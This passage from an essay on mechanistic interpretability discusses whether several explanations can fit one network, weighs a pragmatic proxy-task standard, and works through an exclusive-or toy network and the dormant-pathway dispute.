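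A more serious difficulty is that what a group of explanations has in common depends on which maps are allowed. If lookup tables are allowed, nearly every algorithm belongs to the group, and the members share only the fact that they give the right outputs. The assumptions that Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state can narrow the group, for example that only a few variables are active at a time, or that the data include cases in which the tone of a text changes but its topic does not. Researchers can check the second assumption by looking at the data. But to exclude lookup tables, they need to assume that a network's own variables are simple functions of its activations, and it is less clear how they would check that.

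### Judging explanations by their use

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who worked on the Othello network, and colleagues proposed judging research by its results on proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues describe these as measurable tasks chosen because success at them would bring researchers closer to an ultimate goal. A pragmatist need not worry that several explanations fit, as long as one of them is good enough for the task. Méloux and colleagues also consider this response to their results.

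The exclusive-or network shows how much depends on the task. Suppose that h₂ breaks and stays off, or that somebody adds a third input, which counts towards x₁ + x₂ + x₃ in the same way as the others. In the second case, the thresholds stay the same, so h₂ comes on when at least two inputs are on, and the output is on when exactly one input is on.

| Task | OR and not AND | Counting | One without the other |
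|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the original outputs | Right | Right | Right |
| Predict the outputs when h₂ is always off | Right | Right, if we know how the units encode the count | No prediction |
| Predict the outputs with a third input | Wrong when two inputs are on | Right | Right, if read as "one without the others" |

"OR and not AND" does best when h₂ breaks because it gives that unit a separate function. But if AND means that all inputs are on, it fails with three inputs. When two of the three are on, OR is true and AND is false, so it predicts 1, but the network returns 0. One could say that h₂ never computed AND, only "at least two", which is the same thing when there are two inputs. The counting explanation correctly predicts 0 without this reinterpretation.

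"One without the other" also gets the third task right, although its intermediate steps do not exist in the network. An explanation can therefore succeed at a proxy task while being wrong about how the network works. Joshi and colleagues object to the pragmatic view on similar grounds, arguing that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would do equally well on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Their example is a type of probe that uses features extracted from a language model and becomes unreliable when the data change.

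A pragmatist can answer by choosing better tasks. Adding the broken unit to the list would expose "one without the other". She has to think about rival explanations to choose such tasks, so Joshi and colleagues are right that usefulness does not remove the problem. But she does not need to reduce the rivals to one, as long as those that remain agree about the situations she cares about.

Different goals led to an earlier dispute. According to Méloux and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention may activate pathways that are dormant in ordinary runs, and so give a misleading picture of the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the goal of an explanation resolves the dispute.

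A dormant pathway may be as useful as any other for controlling a model, but it can't explain why the model gave a particular output in an ordinary run, because it wasn't active then. To explain why the small network returned 1 for (1, 0), we need to say that h₁ was on and h₂ was off, and that if x₂ had been on too, h₂ would have come on and the output would have been 0. We could equally well say that the count was 1 and would have been 2 if x₂ had been on.
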